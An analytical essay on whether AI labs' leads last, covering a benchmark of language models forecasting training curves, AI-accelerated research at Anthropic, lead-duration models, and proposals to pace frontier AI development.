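If a language model could tell an engineer which training run to stop and which change to try, a follower could get some of the leader's skill without hiring anyone. Collins said that a ready-to-use device can make a difficult skill routine, and the model would be such a device. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, distinguish between describing a training technique, implementing it in code, and anticipating how it will affect a run. Language models can already describe and implement the common techniques. Engineers learn to anticipate effects mostly by watching many runs, and they rely on this skill to decide whether to give an experiment more chips.

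### Predicting a run from its first fifth

To measure this skill, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called TEA LEAVES from 682 real training runs. It has 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that members of the public posted on Hugging Face. Each run has a curve, which usually shows the loss, or the average reward in reinforcement learning. A forecaster gets the first 20% of the curve, the run's settings, a description and excerpts from the training code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. The researchers tested 11 language models against eight other methods, including curve fitters, which extend the curve mathematically without other information about the run.

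The score compares each forecast with the simplest possible guess, that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

error ratio = error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value

skill = 1 − geometric mean of the error ratios

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that does only as well as repeating the last value scores 0. Suppose a forecaster's average error is 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, and repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios of its error to that baseline are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, and the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another.

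In one of the pretraining runs, the loss of a very small model fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of the run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the actual value was 5.14. The forecast's average error was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value, which gives a skill of 0.96 on that run. With only the curve as input, Claude's average error was 0.58.

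Few forecasts were that good:

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning (loss) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Public runs from Hugging Face | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The 0.04 lead on loss curves is within the margin of error and is weak evidence of training skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71 when it got only the curve and 0.65 when it also got the settings, description and code. The shape of a loss curve already contains most of the answer. On reward curves, the extra information raised Claude's score from 0.33 to 0.43, which accounts for about a third of its lead over the curve fitter.

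No method reliably recognised a run that was about to fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones and allowed each method false alarms on one in five healthy runs. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 36% of the failures, and a simple statistical method caught 41%. Only a rule based on the same measure the researchers had used to label many of the failures caught about half. The researchers suspect that engineers would find better warning signs in what they inspect next, such as the model's outputs, as the DAPO team did when it tracked the length and variety of its model's answers.

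### What improves the forecasts

Seeing similar past runs helped much more than extra effort. The researchers stored 1,726 past runs in a database and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar ones, which cut its error on loss curves by 39%. They excluded runs from the same sweep, which is a set of runs that differ only in a few settings. Three random runs cut the error by only about 3%, and a database of 17 runs gave no clear benefit because it rarely contained a close match.

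Running the models as agents, with the same files, a sandbox for running code and up to twenty turns, cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their scores by at most 0.11 in either direction. The change was no larger when the agents could also search the literature, and the laser builders Collins studied had also needed more than reading.

A small model can acquire much of this skill from public logs. Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 918 past runs in just over an hour on one chip, and it matched Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves. Some of the training runs were distantly related to the test runs, but the model also scored 0.72 on 129 runs that new owners started later, compared with 0.74 for the best language models. A simple decision-tree method scored 0.76 on the same runs, so forecasting a loss curve may require little more than statistics on how earlier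 curves behaved.

None of these small models predicted the main set of reward curves better than repeating the last value would. A 9-billion-parameter version got worse as the researchers added public runs, and its score fell from −0.08 to −0.64.

The clearest evidence that language models can anticipate an effect comes from a sweep of 72 small-model runs that the researchers trained themselves. Some runs had a code change that froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). The change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so it did not show in the early curves. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the cutoff was right 46% of the time.

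However, freezing the embeddings always made the model worse, so a forecaster that always predicted harm would also have got all 36 right. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs, in which the change helped in half of the pairs. In those pairs, both runs had frozen the embeddings earlier, and the change unfroze them. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 pairs right and Claude got 35, while a forecaster that always predicted harm would have got 18.

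These changes had large and fairly predictable effects, and a junior engineer might have done as well. The same sweep also varied the cooldown, the time spent lowering the learning rate at the end of a run, which is a subtler choice and closer to what experienced staff contribute. Claude picked the better run in 73% of those pairs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that a longer cooldown would do harm, but on average it helped slightly.

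### Is newer skill less written down, or are reward curves noisier?

A language model can learn only from what people have recorded, and people have had less time to write about reinforcement learning for reasoning than about pretraining. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models did worst on reward curves and failures, which are also the outcomes researchers write up least. They say their benchmark measures how much of practitioners' tacit knowledge the models have learned. If they are right, the lower score on rewards is a sign of a reset. But the score could also be lower because reward curves fluctuate more, and knowledge doesn't help anyone predict random variation.

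The curve fitter's results support noise as the explanation for the lower scores on reward curves. Its score fell from 0.62 on loss curves to 0.13 on reward curves, even though it uses no text and so missing documentation cannot affect it. The language models' scores fell less, and their lead over the curve fitter grew from 0.04 to 0.30, so whatever they had learned about reinforcement learning was useful.

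In a separate test, the models got two finished curves and two sets of settings, and had to match each curve to its settings. The five strongest models all did better on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Claude Opus 5, one of the five, was right 91% of the time for reinforcement learning and 78% for pretraining. This counts against the idea that models know less about the newer stage. But the pretraining questions may have been harder, because the two stages were tested on different settings. The models almost always recognised the effect of a longer reinforcement learning run, but found the effect of a learning rate hard to recognise.

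Noise probably explains only part of the difference. For the public runs from Hugging Face, Zhao and colleagues fitted the best smooth curve to each run after it had finished, which shows how much of the error comes from scatter around the trend. That curve would score 0.69 on reinforcement learning runs and 0.82 on the others, a difference of 0.13. Three of the language models scored around zero on the reinforcement learning runs and between 0.36 and 0.45 on the others, a difference of about 0.4, so they were also failing to predict the trend itself. They may have lacked knowledge, or the trend may have depended on chance events later in the run.

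The public record also seems thin in other ways. The researchers' pool of past runs contains no controlled sweep of any reinforcement learning setting. Adding more public runs made the small model worse at predicting rewards, but nearly all of those runs were pretraining runs. A later version, trained on almost twice as many reinforcement learning runs, scored 0.22 on a different set of reward curves, compared with −0.09 for the curve fitter. The extra runs may have helped, but the researchers also trained this version for longer and changed other parts of the recipe.

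Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on rewards, because it kept predicting improvements that did not happen. It may have done so because people mostly publish the runs in which the reward went up.

A better test would repeat the embeddings experiment with reinforcement learning, taking half of the changes from published work, such as DAPO's higher clipping limit, and half from a company's unpublished experiments. The two groups would have effects of similar size and equally noisy curves. If language models could predict the effects of the published changes but not the unpublished ones, missing documentation would be limiting them. If they did equally well on both, noise would be the more likely reason for their lower scores on rewards. A company might keep its most surprising findings to itself, so the researchers would also have to check that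 human experts found the two groups about equally hard to predict.

They would need many runs of each version. If a change shifts the final reward by d, and runs with identical settings vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the better version finishes ahead in a single pair with probability

P = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d equals σ, this is 76%, so even a forecaster who understood the change perfectly would seem to be wrong in almost a quarter of the pairs. Comparing the averages of eight runs of each version raises the figure to 98%. Noise hardly mattered in the first embeddings experiment, because the change raised the loss by 0.116 and the random variation was only about 0.006.

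### Who gets the help?

Followers already have access to much of this skill. Anybody could pay to use most of the language models in the study, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was one of the five best at matching settings to curves. Given the full information, it scored 0.61 on loss curves and 0.23 on rewards.

Good forecasts could save a follower some computing power. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten old pretraining sweeps and found that GPT-5.6 Sol could pick a single run to continue in each and finish close to the sweep's best result. Continuing the runs that led at the 20% mark would have taken at least 50% more computing power to do as well. But the savings come from only ten sweeps, and the forecasts gave no advantage on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. So the forecasts help most in pretraining, for which followers already have the most published recipes.

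Leaders can combine the same models with private records. GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 81% when the researchers let it retrieve runs from the same sweep as the run in question, and by 42% when they excluded those runs but kept the same search method. The two tests used slightly different questions, but the difference is large. A company that has tried a new method for months has many such runs. A rival that has just heard of the method has none and would have to pay for experiments to build up its own records.

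Access to code also affects how well the models do. Zhao and colleagues asked them to match curves to runs that differed in how engineers had programmed part of the training. Every model did no better than chance when given only the settings. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it was shown the differences in code. A leader can give a model its own unpublished code, which followers don't have.

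AI might also help a company write down skills that its staff can't explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations between mathematics tutors and pupils, including expert tutors' replies to the pupils' mistakes, and had it write out the steps the experts followed. Novices who studied these steps came closer to the experts' standard than novices who studied the experts' own descriptions of their steps. Tutoring children may be too different from training a frontier model for the method to carry over. If it does carry over, it will help the leader most, because the leader has the records of expert decisions.

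The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how much such models speed up a leader's research, and Lorica summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On those figures, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

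The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much training skill the models have, because an AI that only wrote code faster would speed up research too.

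Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic believes it holds written knowledge that its rivals lack, which makes that knowledge secret rather than tacit.

Outsiders may also learn late how much a leader's models are helping. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress requires twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,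 Cotra (2026) judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed this second threshold, though she had not seen the evidence removed from that report.

According to Cotra, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in less than a year, but he calls the extrapolation naive. In either case, the quality of a company's best model would matter much more than what its engineers know.

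Even without such a rapid change, skill held in an unreleased model spreads differently from skill held by people. A rival that hires an Anthropic engineer gets what the engineer knows but not the model the engineer worked with, so hiring would transfer less skill than it did among Collins's laser builders. But once a company sells a model, every customer can use its skill at the same time, which is much faster than moving staff between laboratories. A leader that delays a release keeps that skill to itself for longer but gives up revenue.

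Followers use AI for parts of training, as DeepSeek and Zhipu did when they prepared tasks for their agents. Zhao and colleagues, who are university researchers, used coding agents to write some of their code and monitor their training jobs. In each case, people had already chosen the method. A follower would gain much more from a model that could work out a method the leader had kept secret, but none of these examples shows a model doing that.

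## What does each pattern imply for how long a lead lasts?

A company that gets five months ahead at each shift is always ahead if shifts come every five months, but only a fifth of the time if they come every 25. Suppose a new paradigm appears every D months and rivals need C months to match the first model that uses it. Then

share of time the originator is ahead = C / D, up to a maximum of 1

Cloutier and colleagues start the reasoning era with o1-preview, which OpenAI released on September 12, 2024, and the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on November 24, 2025. The reasoning era therefore lasted 14.4 months (D). Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, so OpenAI was ahead of them for 59% of that era. They took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. If the agentic era also lasts 14.4 months, until early February 2027, Anthropic will have been ahead of them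 for 33% of it.

"Ahead" here means only that no open-weight model has matched the model that opened the era. OpenAI had already released the stronger o3 by the time open-weight models caught up with o1-preview, and a company that keeps improving can always have the best model even if C/D is small.

The share also depends on the rival. Anthropic needed at most 5.4 months to pass o1-preview on Epoch AI's index, which would give OpenAI a share of 38%. OpenAI passed Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests after 17 days, which gives Anthropic a share of 4%.

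If catching up and paradigm shifts speed up by the same factor, the originator is ahead for the same share of the time. For example, if the catch-up time C falls from 4.8 months to 2.4 and the time between shifts D falls from 14.4 months to 7.2, the originator is still ahead a third of the time. But each lead then lasts only 2.4 months, which is too short for a company that wants four months to test a model before anyone else has an equivalent.

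If the catch-up time (C) is longer than the time between paradigm shifts (D), the leads overlap. With shifts every 12 months and a catch-up time of 18 months, followers always have at least one paradigm still to match, and half the time they have two. Leads may already have overlapped. If the agentic era began with Claude Code in February 2025, D was only 5.4 months, and followers had not yet matched o1-preview when it started. With Lambert's 12 to 18 months between changes of focus, followers with a 4.8-month catch-up time would be behind 27% to 40% of the time.

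A lead's length in months is also an imperfect measure of how much more the leading model can do. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model 4.8 months ahead can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. If the doubling time was seven months in the reasoning era, a model needed a lead of about 8.5 months to have the same advantage. So the lead could have fallen from 8.5 months to 4.8 without the gap in ability shrinking.

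### Who originates the next shift?

Let p be the chance that the current leader also originates the next paradigm. The leader gets C months from the shift it has already made, another C months with probability p, another with probability p², and so on. As long as C is no longer than D, this adds up to

expected months ahead before a rival originates a shift = C / (1 − p)

With a catch-up time of 5 months and a shift every 15 months, the results are:

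| Chance p | Expected shifts in a row | Expected months until a rival originates one | Expected months ahead in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 19 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 75 | 25 |

Doubling rivals' catch-up time would keep the leader ahead for 20 months instead of 10, but raising p from 50% to 80% would keep it ahead even longer. Spending on the search for the next method may therefore protect a lead better than spending on guarding the current one.

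Over four shifts, or 60 months, a company that originates all four new methods is ahead for 20 months and never behind. One that originates two is ahead for 10 months and behind for 10, assuming it catches up at the same speed as its rivals. One that originates none is behind for 20 months. A company that expects to originate fewer than half of the new methods would therefore do better if every company, itself included, published quickly.

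The record is too short to estimate p. OpenAI led in pretraining and then originated reasoning RL, but Anthropic was first with a convincing agent, so the leading company kept its position at one shift out of two. American companies originated both new paradigms. A country should have a higher p than any one company, because it needs only one of its companies to succeed.

China has more companies that might find the next method first than the United States does. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, and notes that few people had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025. If 30 companies each had an independent 2% chance of finding the next method first, there would be a 45% chance that one of them did. But the chances are not independent, because Chinese companies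 face the same shortage of chips. If Yao Shunyu is right that Chinese teams are less willing to explore unproven methods, that would also lower all their chances together.

Having many companies can be a disadvantage once someone has found the method. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can concentrate enough of it in one laboratory. Spreading chips among dozens of companies gives a country more chances to discover a new paradigm but leaves each company less able to scale one up.

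### How the four positions change the lead

If know-how spreads steadily, a lasting lead has to come from something that spreads less easily, such as chips, private data or money. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with about seven times China's computing capacity. Their higher revenue pays for talented engineers, many from China, who also come for the greater computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expected such advantages to reinforce themselves and the gap to widen as export controls took effect, but Epoch AI's general index shows no clear widening so far.

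A lead of this kind also depends on policy. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States keeps its lead by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, but the scenarios fit the erosion view, in which little else holds back a follower that has enough chips. CSIS thinks China already has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, though a frontier model in 2030 may need millions.

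A lead can erode steadily without disappearing. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a blog post from an AI vendor, fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's index and found that the lag would disappear around December 3, 2026. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, reports that the best Chinese model that week, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had switched to harder and more private tests in late October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth on the new version after ranking fourth on the old one. The switch exaggerates how badly the forecast failed, but the model still trailed the leader on the old version.

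On the reset view, a leader has to win its position again at each shift, and p matters more than the size of its current lead. When shifts come more often, some company is ahead more of the time, but each leader can expect a rival to displace it sooner. With a catch-up time of 5 months, moving from a shift every 15 months to one every 10 raises the originator's share of time ahead from a third to a half. If p is 50%, the same change cuts the expected time until a rival originates a shift from 30 months to 20.

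Levelling reverses the first of those effects, because a lead is smallest just after a shift and grows with spending. Suppose two companies start a new stage with $1 million training runs and increase spending tenfold every six months, but the follower cannot spend more than $100 million on a run. They are level for a year. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points on important coding tasks, so the leader is 8 points ahead after 14.4 months and 20 points ahead after 18. If a new paradigm arrives at 14.4 months, the gap never reaches 20 points. A rich company would therefore want each paradigm to last, while a company that is better at finding new methods would want paradigms to change often.

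Under accumulation, how long a lead lasts depends on when the rival started. Suppose each stage takes six months to learn, nobody can learn two at once, and a new stage appears every 14 months. An established follower is behind for six months after each new stage appears, however many stages there have been. A newcomer that starts when the third stage appears has 18 months of learning to do, but the fourth stage arrives in the meantime, so it needs 24. A newcomer that starts one stage later needs 36, because two more stages arrive before it finishes. If each stage took longer to learn than the time between stages, a newcomer could never catch up.

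These delays are probably overestimates for a company that starts from someone else's open-weight model or buys training environments. But this shortcut lasts only as long as others keep supplying those models and environments, and most of the best open-weight models come from established followers rather than the leaders. If Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs, newcomers elsewhere could lose more than the American leaders would gain.

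### When a lead speeds up research

The analysis so far has held C, D and p fixed. A leader whose models help with research could change all three by bringing the next shift forward, improving its own chance of finding it, and leaving rivals with weaker tools for catching up. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which is consistent with this claim.

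Whether this lengthens the lead depends on how much of the speed-up followers share. Let G be the gap, measured in months of progress at the leader's original speed. Then

monthly change in G = leader's speed − follower's own speed − k × G

where k is the fraction of the gap that closes each month because knowledge spreads. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A follower working alone would then move at roughly half the leader's speed. If the leader's speed is 1, the follower's is 0.5 and k is 12.5%, the gap settles at 4 months.

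If only the leader's speed doubles, the gap settles at 12 months of progress at the old speed, or 6 months at the leader's new speed. If the follower's research also becomes twice as fast, the gap settles at 8 months of progress at the old speed, which is still 4 months at the new speed. A shared speed-up therefore leaves the measured lag unchanged, although each month of it covers twice as much progress.

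Qi suspects that research by AI is one reason American models pulled ahead in late 2026, but also asks whether release timing explains the lead. Followers benefit from the models that leaders sell but not from those they hold back. If the gap in unreleased models grew, it would not show up in public tests until the leaders released something.

### When the leader slows down

A leader might also give up some of its lead on purpose. Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. Whether a company or country can risk slowing down depends on what its followers would do in the meantime.

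People often judge whether a slowdown would risk a lead by comparing the length of the slowdown with the current gap. Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a short LessWrong post, that the United States could slow down for about a month without risking its lead. A reply to the post put the gap at six months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, had a score on Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed on April 23.

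*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 1, 2026) objects to using the gap in this way. It argues that the more important question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Chinese models' capabilities come partly from China's own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. A follower that keeps pace by copying will slow down when the leader produces less to copy.

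The equation for the gap shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower starts 4 months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. The table gives the time it would need to draw level:

| Share of the follower's progress from its own research | If the leader stops | If the leader works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 90% | 4.2 months | 8.9 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | Never |

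Whether progress is homegrown or derived matters little if the leader stops completely, because the follower can still copy what the leader has already done. It matters a lot if the leader only slows down. It hardly affects Abu Baker's conclusion, since the gap after a one-month stop would be about three months in every row.

However, the two categories do not exactly match what would stop if the leader slowed. Smuggled chips come from the United States, but they keep running whatever American companies do, so the equation should count them with the follower's own research. CNAS (2026) groups China's responses to export controls into getting more chips (including by smuggling and remote access), industrial espionage, and distillation. Only espionage and distillation depend directly on having a more advanced model or method to copy.

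tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to prevent. In the 50% case, if the leader ended all copying on the day it stopped, the follower would need 8 months to draw level instead of 5.5. If the leader worked at half speed, the gap would stay at 4 months indefinitely. That is the best case for combining the two policies, and it assumes that nothing else leaks.

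Parrack had reached a similar conclusion in October by a different argument: America's real advantage is its lead of several years in computing power, not its lead of a few months in research. A company with much more computing power than a follower could match the follower's research speed with a fraction of it and use the rest for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable, and proposes capping that share at 15%. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so the cap would cut the company's research speed by about half, close to that of a follower working alone.

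Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway improvement by AI that does its own research. A year is longer than nearly all estimates of the present gap, so whether a leader could adopt the cap and stay ahead depends on how much the follower would slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a smaller step, that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than the present gap on almost any measure.

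Lifland still thinks the lead is far too short. He thinks making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would need an agreement with China. If he is right, whether the follower needs 4 months or 9 to catch up makes little difference to what the United States should do. But if an agreement slowed both sides equally, the follower would stay second, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently.

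Others disagree about the danger itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks pacing would hand over the lead, while Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks this fear misjudges what China can do. In effect, they disagree about which row of the table is closest to the truth, and nobody has measured the homegrown share.

Theft could make the pattern irrelevant to how long a lead lasts. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen automated researcher would erase the lead at the worst moment and leave American companies no time for safety. Parrack also concedes that nobody can rely on the lead until security improves. A thief would get whatever skill the model had absorbed, including skill its developers had never written down, so the tacit barrier would protect the lead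 less than it does when only documents leak.

The table also applies only if no new paradigm arrives during the slowdown. If the follower originates one, it leads in the new method for C months, however far behind it was before. A leader that cuts its research computing by three-quarters may also reduce its chance of finding the next paradigm, unless it protects exploratory work from the cut. Protecting that work might take little computing power, if Sutskever is right that testing a new idea takes far less than scaling one up.
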